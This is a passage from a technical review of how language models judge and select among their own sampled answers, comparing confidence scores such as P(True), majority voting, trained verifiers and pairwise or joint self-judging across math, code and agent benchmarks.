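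In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), Hu took the best of several confidence signals for each model and found AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.89 across six open-weight families, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In the Qwen2.5 series, the AUROC was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.78 at 7 billion and 0.81 at 72 billion, so the improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues saw may level off.

### Why good self-evaluation need not help selection

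Suppose a model generates ten samples for each of two questions, and nine are correct for the first question and one for the second. A judge gives 0.9 to every sample of the first question and 0.1 to every sample of the second. The judge is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the samples it scores at 0.9 are correct and 10% of those it scores at 0.1 are correct.

The judge's AUROC over all twenty samples is also high. The ten correct and ten wrong samples make 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong sample. In 81 pairs, the correct sample belongs to the first question and the wrong one to the second, so the judge ranks the correct one higher. In 18 pairs, both samples belong to the same question and tie. In the remaining pair, the judge ranks the wrong sample higher. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

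Yet best-of-n selection with this judge doesn't improve accuracy. The judge gives every sample for a question the same score, so the choice among them is random and accuracy stays at 50%. If the model draws eight new samples per question at the same success rates, pass@8 averages 78%, but accuracy with the judge choosing is still 50%. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a version of this example with scores of 1 and 0, and Taubenfeld and colleagues give one with success rates of 95% and 5%.

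A badly calibrated judge can still select perfectly. A judge that gives 0.99 to every correct sample and 0.98 to every wrong one has a calibration error of about 0.49 on the same twenty samples, but its top-scored sample is always correct if the pool contains a correct answer.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) states the general relation:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

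Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both samples answer the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5, and the between-question AUROC is 81/82. With one answer per question, λ is zero, so the pooled AUROC includes no comparisons between answers to the same question, which are the comparisons selection requires. This applies to the AUROCs of Yeom and colleagues and of Hu, who compare answers to different questions.

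Even when researchers draw many samples per question, pooling them means that most correct–wrong pairs compare answers to different questions. Zhou and colleagues scored answers by how certain the model was of each token as it wrote, which is a different measure from P(True). On average, 99% of their correct–wrong pairs came from different questions. The AUROC was 0.799 for the pooled answers but only 0.583 for pairs from the same question.

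The most direct evidence on P(True) comes from Taubenfeld and colleagues, who drew 30 samples per question from nine open-weight models on four reasoning benchmarks. They measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question, where chance is 50%. The calibration errors below are the values after rescaling.

| Confidence score | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination |
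|---|---|---|
| Written verdict, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Written score, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The best-calibrated score was the worst at telling apart answers to the same question. P(True) was the best at this, though it was still much closer to chance than to perfect.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a judge chooses between two sampled answers. Exactly one of them is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, a random choice is right half the time, while the judge is right with probability A, its within-question discrimination. The judge's gain over random choice is therefore 2p(1 − p)(A − ½). The headroom, which is the gain from a perfect judge, is p(1 − p), so the recovered share is 2A − 1. For P(True), A is 62.3%, which gives a share of about a quarter.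 The formula also holds across many questions if each is weighted by its number of correct–wrong pairs, as in Taubenfeld and colleagues' measure. With more than two samples, A alone does not determine the result.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a higher figure for confidence that models state in words. Among attempts at questions with identical difficulty scores, the AUROC averaged 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. But one of these questions can still be easier than another for a particular model, so this control is weaker than comparing answers to the same question.

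### Hidden factual knowledge

Within-question ranking can also show whether a model holds knowledge that its answers don't reveal. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts that are hard to guess, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. Each model gave its default answer and 1,000 randomly sampled answers to each question. If the reference answer wasn't among them, the researchers added it. For each question, they then paired correct answers with wrong ones and measured the share of pairs in which different scores ranked the correct answer higher.

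Answer likelihood is the probability that the model would write the answer, and P(True) measures how likely the model rates the answer to be correct when asked. The third score came from a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it processes a question and an answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with a correct answer that the model gave by default and a wrong answer that it also sometimes gave. Using both answers to the same question pushed the probe to learn what separates correct answers from wrong ones, rather than familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

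P(True) ranked answers better than likelihood did for every model and every type of fact, and the probe ranked them better than P(True) did. On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best alternative's. Its lead was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

The three scores differed on the question of who produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a likelihood of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, probably because BMW makes an engine with the same code. P(True) was 98% for both "Volvo Buses", which is correct, and "BMW Group", which is wrong. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Likelihood scored the correct answer higher in three of them, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight.

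P(True)'s lead over likelihood suggests that models can recognise some facts they rarely produce, even in trivia, where checking seems to offer little advantage. Part of that lead may reflect wording instead of knowledge. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct, but a model will write "heart attack" far more often. Likelihood therefore ranks rare wordings of a correct answer below common wrong answers, while a good judge accepts both wordings. They propose correcting for this by subtracting the answer's log-probability under a prompt that asks for an incorrect answer. Gekhman and colleagues' likelihood scores don't include this correction.

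The probe's lead over P(True) suggests that the activations contain information about correctness that the model's verdict doesn't use. The probe had the advantage of labelled training questions. These can teach it how correctness shows up in the activations, but not the facts in the test, which the researchers kept out of the training data. A more serious limitation is that the researchers compared the probe with P(True) using only one prompt and no written reasoning. A better judging procedure might close some of the gap, so the 40% doesn't measure what the model could never express.

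Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to select an answer from the 1,000 samples, though they didn't test P(True) for this. A random sample was correct 13.3% of the time, and the pool contained a correct answer for 44.3% of questions. Accuracy was 22.0% with majority voting, 22.3% with likelihood and 23.7% with the probe. The probe achieved about a third of the possible gain over random selection, only slightly more than the simpler methods. The researchers suggest that many of the correct answers it missed were lucky guesses, which the model lacked the knowledge to recognise as correct.

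Selectors could not choose other correct answers because the model never produced them in 1,000 attempts. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked such an answer above every wrong one. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the pools, the probe's selection accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%. Drawing more samples is unlikely to produce the same gain. For Mistral 7B's answers about authors, the last 200 of the 1,000 samples added only 0.3 percentage points to the total probability of the answers found.

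## Majority voting compared with model-scored reranking

In Gekhman and colleagues' trivia test, majority voting improved on a random pick almost as much as their trained probe did. If a judge only favours the answers the model reaches most often, counting the final answers gives the same information without a judge. Majority voting is therefore a rival explanation for gains from self-selection wherever a program can match final answers.

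### What a vote measures

Suppose 40% of a model's samples for a question reach the right answer, and the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong answers. Majority voting, with ties broken at random, picks the right answer 71% of the time with eight samples and about 97% with 32. Voting helps because the errors are split among several answers, so no wrong answer gets many votes. The gain would be the same even if the model couldn't tell a good solution from a bad one.

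Now suppose 30% of samples reach the right answer, 50% reach the same wrong answer, and the remaining 20% all differ. Voting is right 26% of the time with eight samples, and its accuracy falls towards zero as the number of samples grows. Training that rewarded the majority answer would reinforce the mistake. Only a judge can favour the right answer over the more common wrong one. The judge from the earlier example, which accepts 80% of correct samples and 30% of wrong ones, is right 53% of the time with eight samples.

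The same judge loses to voting on the question with scattered errors. Correct answers make up 64% of the samples it accepts there (0.32/0.50), so best-of-n levels off at 64% while voting approaches 100%. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) write in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that to beat the vote, a judge must agree with the majority when the majority is right and pick out the correct minority answer when the majority is wrong.

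Weighted voting combines the two methods by weighting each sample's vote in proportion to the judge's score. With an accept-or-reject judge, only the accepted samples count. On the question where a wrong answer leads, the right answer gets votes from 24% of all samples (0.3 × 0.8) and the popular wrong answer from 15% (0.5 × 0.3). The right answer therefore leads, and accuracy approaches 100% as the pool grows, while best-of-n with the same judge stays at 53%.

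This works as long as the judge favors the right answer by a larger factor than the wrong answer outnumbers it. Here the judge accepts the right answer 2.7 times as often as the wrong one, and the wrong answer is only 1.7 times as common. If the judge made the same mistake as the generator and accepted the popular wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer would win 30 to 24.

### Selectors given the same samples

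*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting over solutions that a model reasons out in writing. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The 56.5% comes from choosing the most likely word at each step, so it isn't pass@1.

Likelihood ranking returns the sampled solution that the model gave the highest probability. On a GPT-3 model, it gained much less than voting from the same number of samples. A model can reach one answer through many different solutions, each with a low probability. The vote count estimates their combined probability, while likelihood ranking scores each solution separately.

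Weighting PaLM's votes by likelihood, adjusted for length, gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, about the same as plain voting. The adjusted likelihoods were so similar that the weights hardly mattered, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the model could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions. When they averaged the weights for each answer instead of adding them up, accuracy fell to 22.1%. Averaging removes the count, which held nearly all the useful information, so an answer that appeared once can beat one that appeared thirty times.

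Later work looked for better signals in the model's token probabilities. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far the model's predictions are from giving every possible token the same probability:

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) × Σ log(V × p)

The sum runs over all n positions in the answer and all V tokens in the vocabulary, and p is the probability of each token at each position. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a score of 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. Likelihood uses only the probability of the token the model wrote, whereas self-certainty uses the whole distribution.

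Kang and colleagues compared several selectors on MATH, using samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Selector | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| First sample with a readable answer | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Highest average self-certainty per answer | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Written choice of the most consistent sample | 54.7% | – |
| Majority voting | 58.6% | 63.4% |
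| Votes weighted by self-certainty rank | 58.9% | 64.1% |

For the written choice, the model reads all the samples and picks the one most consistent with the rest. In the larger pools, the samples often exceeded the model's context window. In the weighted vote, the sample ranked r-th of N by self-certainty counts as (N − r + 1)^1.2 votes. With eight samples, the most certain one counts as about 12 votes and the least certain as one.

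Self-certainty contains information about correctness, since choosing the most certain sample gives accuracy 5.5 to 7.6 points higher than choosing the first readable one. But majority voting raises accuracy more, and adding self-certainty to the vote raises it by only 0.3 to 0.7 points further. Even that gain may be slightly overstated, because Kang and colleagues tried several exponents and the best one depended on the number of samples.

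Confidence scores have done worse on newer models. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested self-certainty and two scores based on DeepConf, a method from August 2025. The DeepConf scores average the model's confidence over only the last 2,048 tokens or the last 20% of a response. With 64 samples, picking the response with the highest self-certainty scored below pass@1 in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. One DeepConf score did so in six and the other in seven, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

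On problems from HMMT, a university-run mathematics competition for school students, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a pass@1 of 76.5%. Choosing answers by self-certainty lowered this to 68.0%, and the DeepConf scores lowered it to 73.3% and 69.3%. Majority voting raised it to 92.7%. Weighting the votes by self-certainty gave between 90.0% and 93.3%, and the lightest weighting did best. Kong and colleagues, who ran these tests, were promoting a rival score. They also calculated confidence from only the five most likely tokens at each position, so they didn't test self-certainty exactly as Kang and colleagues define it.

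Even a judge trained on labelled solutions can lose to voting. Montgomery and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on solutions that an automatic checker had marked right or wrong. It reads a solution and gives it a score, without writing anything. They applied it to 32 samples per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and two other benchmarks:

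| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Best-of-n | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Votes weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Average score, with a penalty for few votes | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Reranking with the verifier's scores raised accuracy by 12 points over pass@1 on AIME 2024, but voting raised it by 16. Combining the scores with the vote counts gave the best result on every benchmark. The penalty in the last row makes it harder for a rare answer to win because of one very high score. With 32 samples, it takes 0.87 off the score of an answer that appeared once and 0.11 off the score of one that appeared 15 times. These results show that voting is hard to beat, but they don't measure self-judgment, because the verifier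 had outside information from its training labels.

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) also combine signals in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*. They train a small ranking model on five features, including an answer's frequency and the consistency of the reasoning behind it. They report a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than plain voting, with the largest gains on question answering.

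### Judging or sampling at equal cost

The comparisons so far match only the number of samples, which leaves out the cost of judging. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included that cost. Their judge writes out a check of each solution and ends with a yes-or-no verdict. It does this several times per solution, and the selector averages the results. With S solutions and V verdicts per solution, the cost, measured in solutions, is:

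S × (1 + λV)

λ is the length of a verdict relative to a solution. If the two are equally long (λ = 1), eight solutions with 32 verdicts each take as much compute as 264 solutions, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote over 264 solutions.

Singhi and colleagues tested two models that judged their own solutions without being trained as judges. On MATH, Llama-3.3-70B needed four times as much computation as voting to match its best result, and 64 times as much to improve on it by 1.7%. On GPQA, Llama needed 256 times as much for a 2.5% improvement. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, needed four times as much to match voting on AIME 2025 and 16 times as much for a 2.5% improvement. The researchers used only 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA problems, so Llama's improvements amount to about two problems on each benchmark.

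At low token budgets, generating more samples improves accuracy more than using the same tokens for judging. This changes when the vote stops improving, which happened at around 128 samples in the tests of Llama-3.1-8B. After that, extra samples mostly confirm the answer that is already winning, and only judging can overturn it.

The small improvements over the best vote are the strongest evidence here that judging differs from voting. If the judge merely solved the problem again each time and checked whether its answer matched the candidate's, a candidate's average verdict would be the share of new solutions that reached the same answer. Best-of-n would then return the majority answer, as voting does. If the improvement is real, the judge must get something from reading the solutions, but there are too few test problems to be sure that it is.

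Training the judge reduces the computation it needs. Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on checks written by GPT-4o, which had access to the reference solutions. The trained judge needed up to 16 times less computation than the untrained one for the same accuracy. On MATH, it still needed eight times as much computation as voting to match voting's accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. The trained judge helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled the accuracy of voting, using 256 times the computation. Part of that gain comes from GPT-4o, whose checks were used to train the judge.

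They also worked out how to divide a budget between solutions and verdicts. The best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of verdicts per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. If the budget grows tenfold, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts per solution.

A judge that only outputs a score avoids most of this computation. In tests by Montgomery and colleagues, scoring 32 solutions with the small verifier added 2% to the computation needed to generate them. Writing one verdict per solution with Heimdall, a separately trained 32-billion-parameter verifier, took about 55% more computation than generating the solutions. When both methods used the same total computation, weighted voting with the small verifier beat Heimdall's best configuration up to roughly the amount needed to generate 35 solutions.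 Above that, Heimdall did better.

### Vision-language models

In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared voting with self-verification on image-based questions from GeoQA, which covers geometry, and MathVista, which covers visual mathematics more broadly. They tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, all trained with reinforcement learning to reason about images. Each model produced four or eight answers, then read them together and picked the one it judged best.

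Voting scored higher than self-verification in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, benchmark and sample count. The margins varied widely. With four samples on MathVista, VL-Rethinker-7B scored 75.4% with voting and 75.0% with self-verification. With eight samples on GeoQA, VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 48.3% with voting and 23.5% with self-verification, which was well below the 44.2% it scored by choosing the most likely word at each step.

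Even picking at random is unlikely to cause a fall of 20 points, so something else probably went wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses of the two VLAA-Thinker models to a tendency to solve the question again instead of choosing a response as instructed. Those results reflect how well the models followed the judging prompt more than how well they recognised correct answers. Wu and colleagues used only one prompt, but *When to Rethink* (2026) found that self-verification in vision-language models depends on both the prompt and the model's ability, and that no single prompt is best across tasks.

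They also report that the judge did better without the image, and take this as a sign that it ignores visual information. Their figures support the weaker claim that the judges didn't make good use of the image. Removing it helped in ten of the 20 combinations, hurt in nine and made no difference in one, whereas it should have hurt fairly consistently if the judges were using the image well.

### Answers that cannot be counted

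Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so in a majority vote each gets one vote and the winner is a random sample. Wang and colleagues note that voting could extend to open-ended text if there were a good measure of whether two outputs agree. For code, a developer could run the programs on the same inputs and group those with matching outputs. Without such a measure, the baseline for a selector is pass@1, the success rate of a single sample, and vote counting can't explain the selector's gain over it.

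The evidence on code is mixed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, Kang and colleagues found that selecting a program by self-certainty beat generating one from the most likely word at each step for both models. Asking the model to name the most consistent program helped Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B but hurt the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On newer problems from the same benchmark, Kong and colleagues found that self-certainty scored below pass@1 for three of four models. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which improved from 47.8% to 54.9%.

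Kong and colleagues trace the failures to hard problems. On problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved less than 20% of the time, its wrong programs had higher average confidence than its correct ones, and the highest confidence scores went disproportionately to wrong programs. They suggest that such responses commit to an approach too early. Their own score is the confidence at the end of a response minus three times the confidence near the start. It raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7% when they applied it to the reasoning alone, but lowered accuracy to 62.2% when they included the final answer.

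They also used their score on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real faults in existing code. Whenever the agent was about to make a large edit, it sampled 32 versions and kept the one with the highest score. The share of faults it fixed rose from 23.0% to 26.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 65.3% to 67.3% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Choosing randomly among the 32 versions would be the same as running the agent normally, so the scores must contain some information about which edits work.

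Majority voting is even harder to apply to proofs and essays. Every attempted proof of a theorem ends with the same statement, whether or not the argument is valid, so a selector has to assess the steps. An essay has no final answer, and the most typical essay in a pool may not be the best.

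## Selection accuracy as the number of samples grows

As the pool grows, pass@N cannot fall, but selection accuracy may level off or fall. Researchers saw both outcomes before models commonly judged their own work. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a separate verifier to score solutions to GSM8K problems and returned the highest-scoring one. This improved accuracy significantly, but accuracy fell when the pool became very large.

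In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that pass@N often grew by a similar amount each time they multiplied the number of samples by a constant factor. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250. Software tests can pick out the working fixes there, so accuracy rises as much as pass@N. Where a selector had to choose without an automatic check, accuracy levelled off while pass@N kept rising.

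### Self-selection from 128 answers

Buvanesh and colleagues tested whether a larger judging budget closes this gap. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on problems from the HMMT mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench and logic puzzles. Each model wrote 128 answers per question, then judged its own answers. The researchers compared scoring each answer alone, the pairwise tournament of Singh and colleagues, and their own method, which scores answers jointly in groups of four.

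Joint scoring reached the highest accuracy on mathematics and puzzles, 2 to 7 points above the better of the other two methods. On code, all three methods did about equally well. Even joint scoring stopped improving before it reached the ceiling, pass@128, and ended 14.3 points below it on average across the six combinations of model and benchmark.

Another experiment varied the number of samples from 8 to 128, using GPT-OSS-20B and the pairwise tournament. Selection accuracy rose only modestly on both HMMT and LiveCodeBench, while the gap between it and pass@N grew from about 5 points to 11 on LiveCodeBench and from about 6 to 11 on HMMT. The judge failed to pick a correct answer for most of the questions where only the larger pools contained one.

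### Why repeated judging reaches a limit

To explain the plateau, Buvanesh and colleagues measure ranking error. They take every pair of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, and count the share of pairs in which the wrong answer scores at least as high. A judge's scores vary between runs, so each pair has a probability p of ending up in the wrong order. That probability splits into two parts:

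p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the judge gets a pair wrong half the time, both are 0.25. If it gets the pair wrong every time, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. So high variance means the judge is inconsistent, while high bias with low variance means it keeps making the same mistake.

Averaging repeated scores reduces only the errors caused by inconsistent scoring. Suppose a correct answer gets 6 out of 10 on average and a wrong one gets 5, and single scores are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 2. The wrong answer scores higher 36% of the time with one score per answer, but only 8% of the time with an average of 16. If the two averages are swapped, going from one score to 16 raises the chance that the wrong answer scores higher from 64% to 92%.

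Now suppose that the correct answer has the higher average in 80% of pairs, and the wrong answer has it in the other 20%:

| Scores per answer | Ranking error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7% | 18.6% | 23.1% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| 16 | 24.7% | 17.5% | 7.2% |
| 64 | 20.1% | 19.9% | 0.2% |

The ranking error falls towards 20% but no lower, because the judge rates the wrong answer higher on average in 20% of pairs. Squared bias dips at first, because averaging corrects some pairs that the judge got wrong by chance, and then settles near 20%.

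The measured curves look similar. With joint scoring, variance fell by 19% to 28% between the tenth and twentieth rounds, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers extended the variance curves to an unlimited number of rounds and estimate that bias would then make up 91% to 99% of the error.

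That last estimate is less informative than it seems. With unlimited averaging, every pair settles into a fixed order unless the two average scores are exactly equal, so the variance disappears and bias accounts for all the remaining error. This is true even for a judge that gets only one pair in a thousand wrong. The useful measure is the amount of error that remains. When Qwen3.5-4B judged its own programs, the ranking error after 20 rounds was 0.23, of which 0.18 was squared bias. The program it selected was correct 57.0% of the time.

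The plateau also appears in a much stronger model. Gemini-3.1-Pro attempted each task in Terminal-Bench-2.1 eight times, and joint scoring selected one attempt. Accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, while variance kept falling and bias stayed flat. In this test the judge compared summaries of the attempts, so some of the gap may come from details that the summaries left out.

### Scoring answers in random groups

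Repeating a judgment can't remove its bias, so a better judge needs different information. In joint scoring, the judge sees other answers to the same question, and Buvanesh and colleagues give an example of how this can help. An HMMT problem asks for the smallest possible value of a product of three positive numbers. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions, 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576, so majority voting picks the wrong answer. The wrong solutions assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, which the problem doesn't say.

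The researchers followed one of the wrong solutions through 20 evaluations under each method. It scored 10 out of 10 in 19 evaluations when judged alone, but 1 or 2 in 17 evaluations when judged in random groups of four. In one of these groups, the judge identified that the final answers differed, checked whether the smaller value was allowed, and found the false assumption. This is a single, favourable example, but the measurements also show that scoring answers alone produced more bias than scoring them together.

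Comparison works best here when the group contains a correct solution. On this problem, a wrong solution shares its random group of four with at least one correct solution 73% of the time. If only one of the 128 solutions were correct, the figure would be 2.4%. Joint scoring therefore helps less on questions where correct solutions are rare, which are also the questions where a larger pool may contain a correct solution when a smaller one doesn't.

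Studies disagree on how to choose which answers to compare. The tournament of Singh and colleagues pairs answers with similar scores, on the theory that close comparisons are the most informative. With 16 programs per problem and 48 comparisons, this method scored 76.3% on LiveCodeBench, against 72.5% for random pairs, a difference of five problems out of 131. With 128 answers, Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs did as well or better at larger budgets. Close comparisons gave less consistent results, which raised the variance, although on code they also lowered the bias. The best pairing may depend on the number of answers and the budget, but a five-problem difference is too small to establish that.

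Judges can also score unfinished solutions. In a search experiment by Buvanesh and colleagues, the models paused every 2,048 tokens for the first four stages, judged the partial solutions in groups, and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. Judging each partial solution three times instead of once raised final accuracy by 2 to 6 points across both models and three benchmarks, but final accuracy again fell short of pass@N.

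### Larger pools in self-aggregation

In recursive self-aggregation, the model reads a few answers drawn at random from the pool and writes a new answer that combines and improves them. It repeats this until it has a new pool of the same size for the next round. The method includes no explicit judgment of which answers to keep.

Buvanesh and colleagues ran ten rounds of this on LiveCodeBench with GPT-OSS-20B. Increasing the pool from 8 to 128 answers took about 16 times as much compute and lowered final accuracy by 6 points. The gap between final accuracy and pass@N grew from about 12 points to 26.

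On one problem, part of the damage came from attempted tool calls. The task requires a complete program and allows no tools, but 5.8% of the first 128 responses included an attempt to call a tool to test the code, and nearly all such responses fail. When the model built later responses from these, it copied the tool calls, and by the last round 40% of the pool contained them. With a pool of eight, tool calls stayed rare.

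Arithmetic suggests why. At a rate of 5.8%, a pool of eight has a 62% chance of containing no such response, and then the habit has nothing to spread from. A pool of 128 almost certainly contains several. If each new answer draws on four old ones, about 21% of the first combinations include at least one such response. A large pool is therefore more likely to contain rare mistakes as well as rare correct answers, and aggregation can spread either.

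When the researchers used a judge to score the pool after each round and passed on only the better half, tool calls on that problem dropped to almost zero and accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. Across the whole benchmark, larger pools now raised accuracy instead of lowering it.

Singh and colleagues found another drawback of aggregation. Pass@N fell with each round for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so the models were discarding or corrupting correct answers they already had. A selector leaves the pool unchanged, so a better judge can still find any correct answers in it later.

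### Eight attempts at competition problems

An independent test with a smaller pool also found a wide gap between how often the pool contains a correct answer and how often the model selects one. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a 2026 workshop paper, Jain had GPT-5.4-mini choose among eight of its own solutions to each of 86 AIME problems. The pool contained a correct answer for 54.7% of the problems (pass@8), but the model selected one for only 41.9%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses contribute little to pass@8.

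The recovered share was 36%, which implies a pass@1 of about 35%. Self-selection therefore gained roughly 7 points, or six problems, and missed another eleven for which the pool contained a correct answer. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Jain calls the shortfall a structural ceiling on a model's ability to improve itself, but the experiment doesn't vary the judging budget enough to establish one. The claim that the shortfall widens as models become more capable rests on a comparison of two models. The stronger generator had the larger shortfall in points, but a shortfall in points can widen while the recovered share rises.

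Jain then replaced the judge. Compared with self-selection, a stronger model from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points, or three problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, or two problems. If each problem were equally likely to move either way, three problems would all move in the same direction one time in four. The results fit the idea that a judge should be at least as capable as the generator, but the differences are far too small to support it alone.

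### Studies in which more judging keeps helping

The most optimistic results come from Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. They drew 200 solutions per question from Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the same model check each one up to 50 times, giving a yes-or-no verdict each time. The selector averaged the verdicts. If several solutions came within 5 percentage points of the best average, the model compared them in pairs. The numbers of questions answered correctly were:

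| Method | AIME 2024 (of 15) | MATH (of 500) | LiveBench Math (of 200) | LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Majority of 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Self-selection from 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Self-selection beat voting on every benchmark, and accuracy was still rising at the largest budgets. Each figure comes from a single run, and the lead on AIME is only four problems, but the lead of 22 questions on LiveBench Reasoning is harder to attribute to chance. The extra computation doesn't explain its lead on AIME. Checking each of 200 solutions 50 times takes about 10,000 calls, and a majority vote over 10,000 samples was no more accurate on AIME than a vote over 50.

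A judge can pick out a correct solution that a majority vote would miss. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions reached the same wrong answer and only one was correct. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks, while the highest-scoring wrong answer passed 76%.

Zhao and colleagues also report an effect they call implicit scaling. Among questions for which the pool contained a correct answer, the judge chose correctly more often as the pool grew, even though a larger pool offers more wrong answers that might fool it. They attribute this to differences in quality among correct solutions. A larger pool is more likely to include one that justifies every step, which is easier to verify than one that reaches the right answer carelessly. In the terms of Yano and colleagues, the best score among the correct answers rises faster than the best score among the wrong ones.

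The size of this effect is uncertain. To reduce noise, the researchers left out questions that a majority of 200 samples answered correctly, and those where the samples were almost all right or almost all wrong. The judge probably does well on many of the omitted questions even with a small pool, so accuracy over a full benchmark would rise less steeply.

Singh and colleagues also found that extra judging improved accuracy, using pools of 8 to 32 answers and up to three comparisons per answer. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from a pass@1 of 40.2% to 63.9% after 48 comparisons among 16 programs. On easy problems, pass@1 was already 99.3%, which left almost nothing to gain. They then tested selection among repairs to real software from SWE-bench Lite, with Gemini 2.5 Flash generating eight candidates per bug. Taking the first candidate fixed 26.3% of the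 bugs, scoring candidates separately fixed 28.3%, and comparing them in pairs fixed 33.3%. The judge saw only the bug description and the proposed changes, and did not run any code.

Kwok and colleagues used a separate judge, so their results don't measure self-selection. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task, which raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, so the recovered share was 38%, though the gain was only three of the benchmark's 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt from each of three models, the recovered share was 25%.

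The researchers measured the effect of repetition by counting how often the judge scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task. The judge ranked 74.7% of pairs correctly with one evaluation and 77.5% with the average of 16, and most of the improvement came from the early evaluations. The researchers attribute the diminishing returns to biases that recur from one evaluation to the next, the same limit that Buvanesh and colleagues describe. Combining different questions also improved accuracy. The judge ranked between 75.2% and 76.4% of pairs correctly when it was asked only whether an attempt met the specification, produced the right output format or showed signs of errors, and 78.3% when the three scores were averaged.

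Repeating evaluations can also look more useful than it is if the scoring scale is coarse. Averaging 16 evaluations cut the tie rate of whole-number scores from 27% to 5.5%, so part of the improvement came from breaking ties. The probability-weighted scores described earlier never tied, and one evaluation with them was about as accurate as 16 with whole-number scores.

These findings are mostly consistent with the plateau, because the studies cover different ranges. Singh and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues worked with small pools, where a few extra comparisons remove a lot of variance. When Buvanesh and colleagues ran the pairwise tournament on larger pools with bigger budgets, its accuracy levelled off. The studies also use different measures, and accuracy can keep rising with N while falling further below pass@N.

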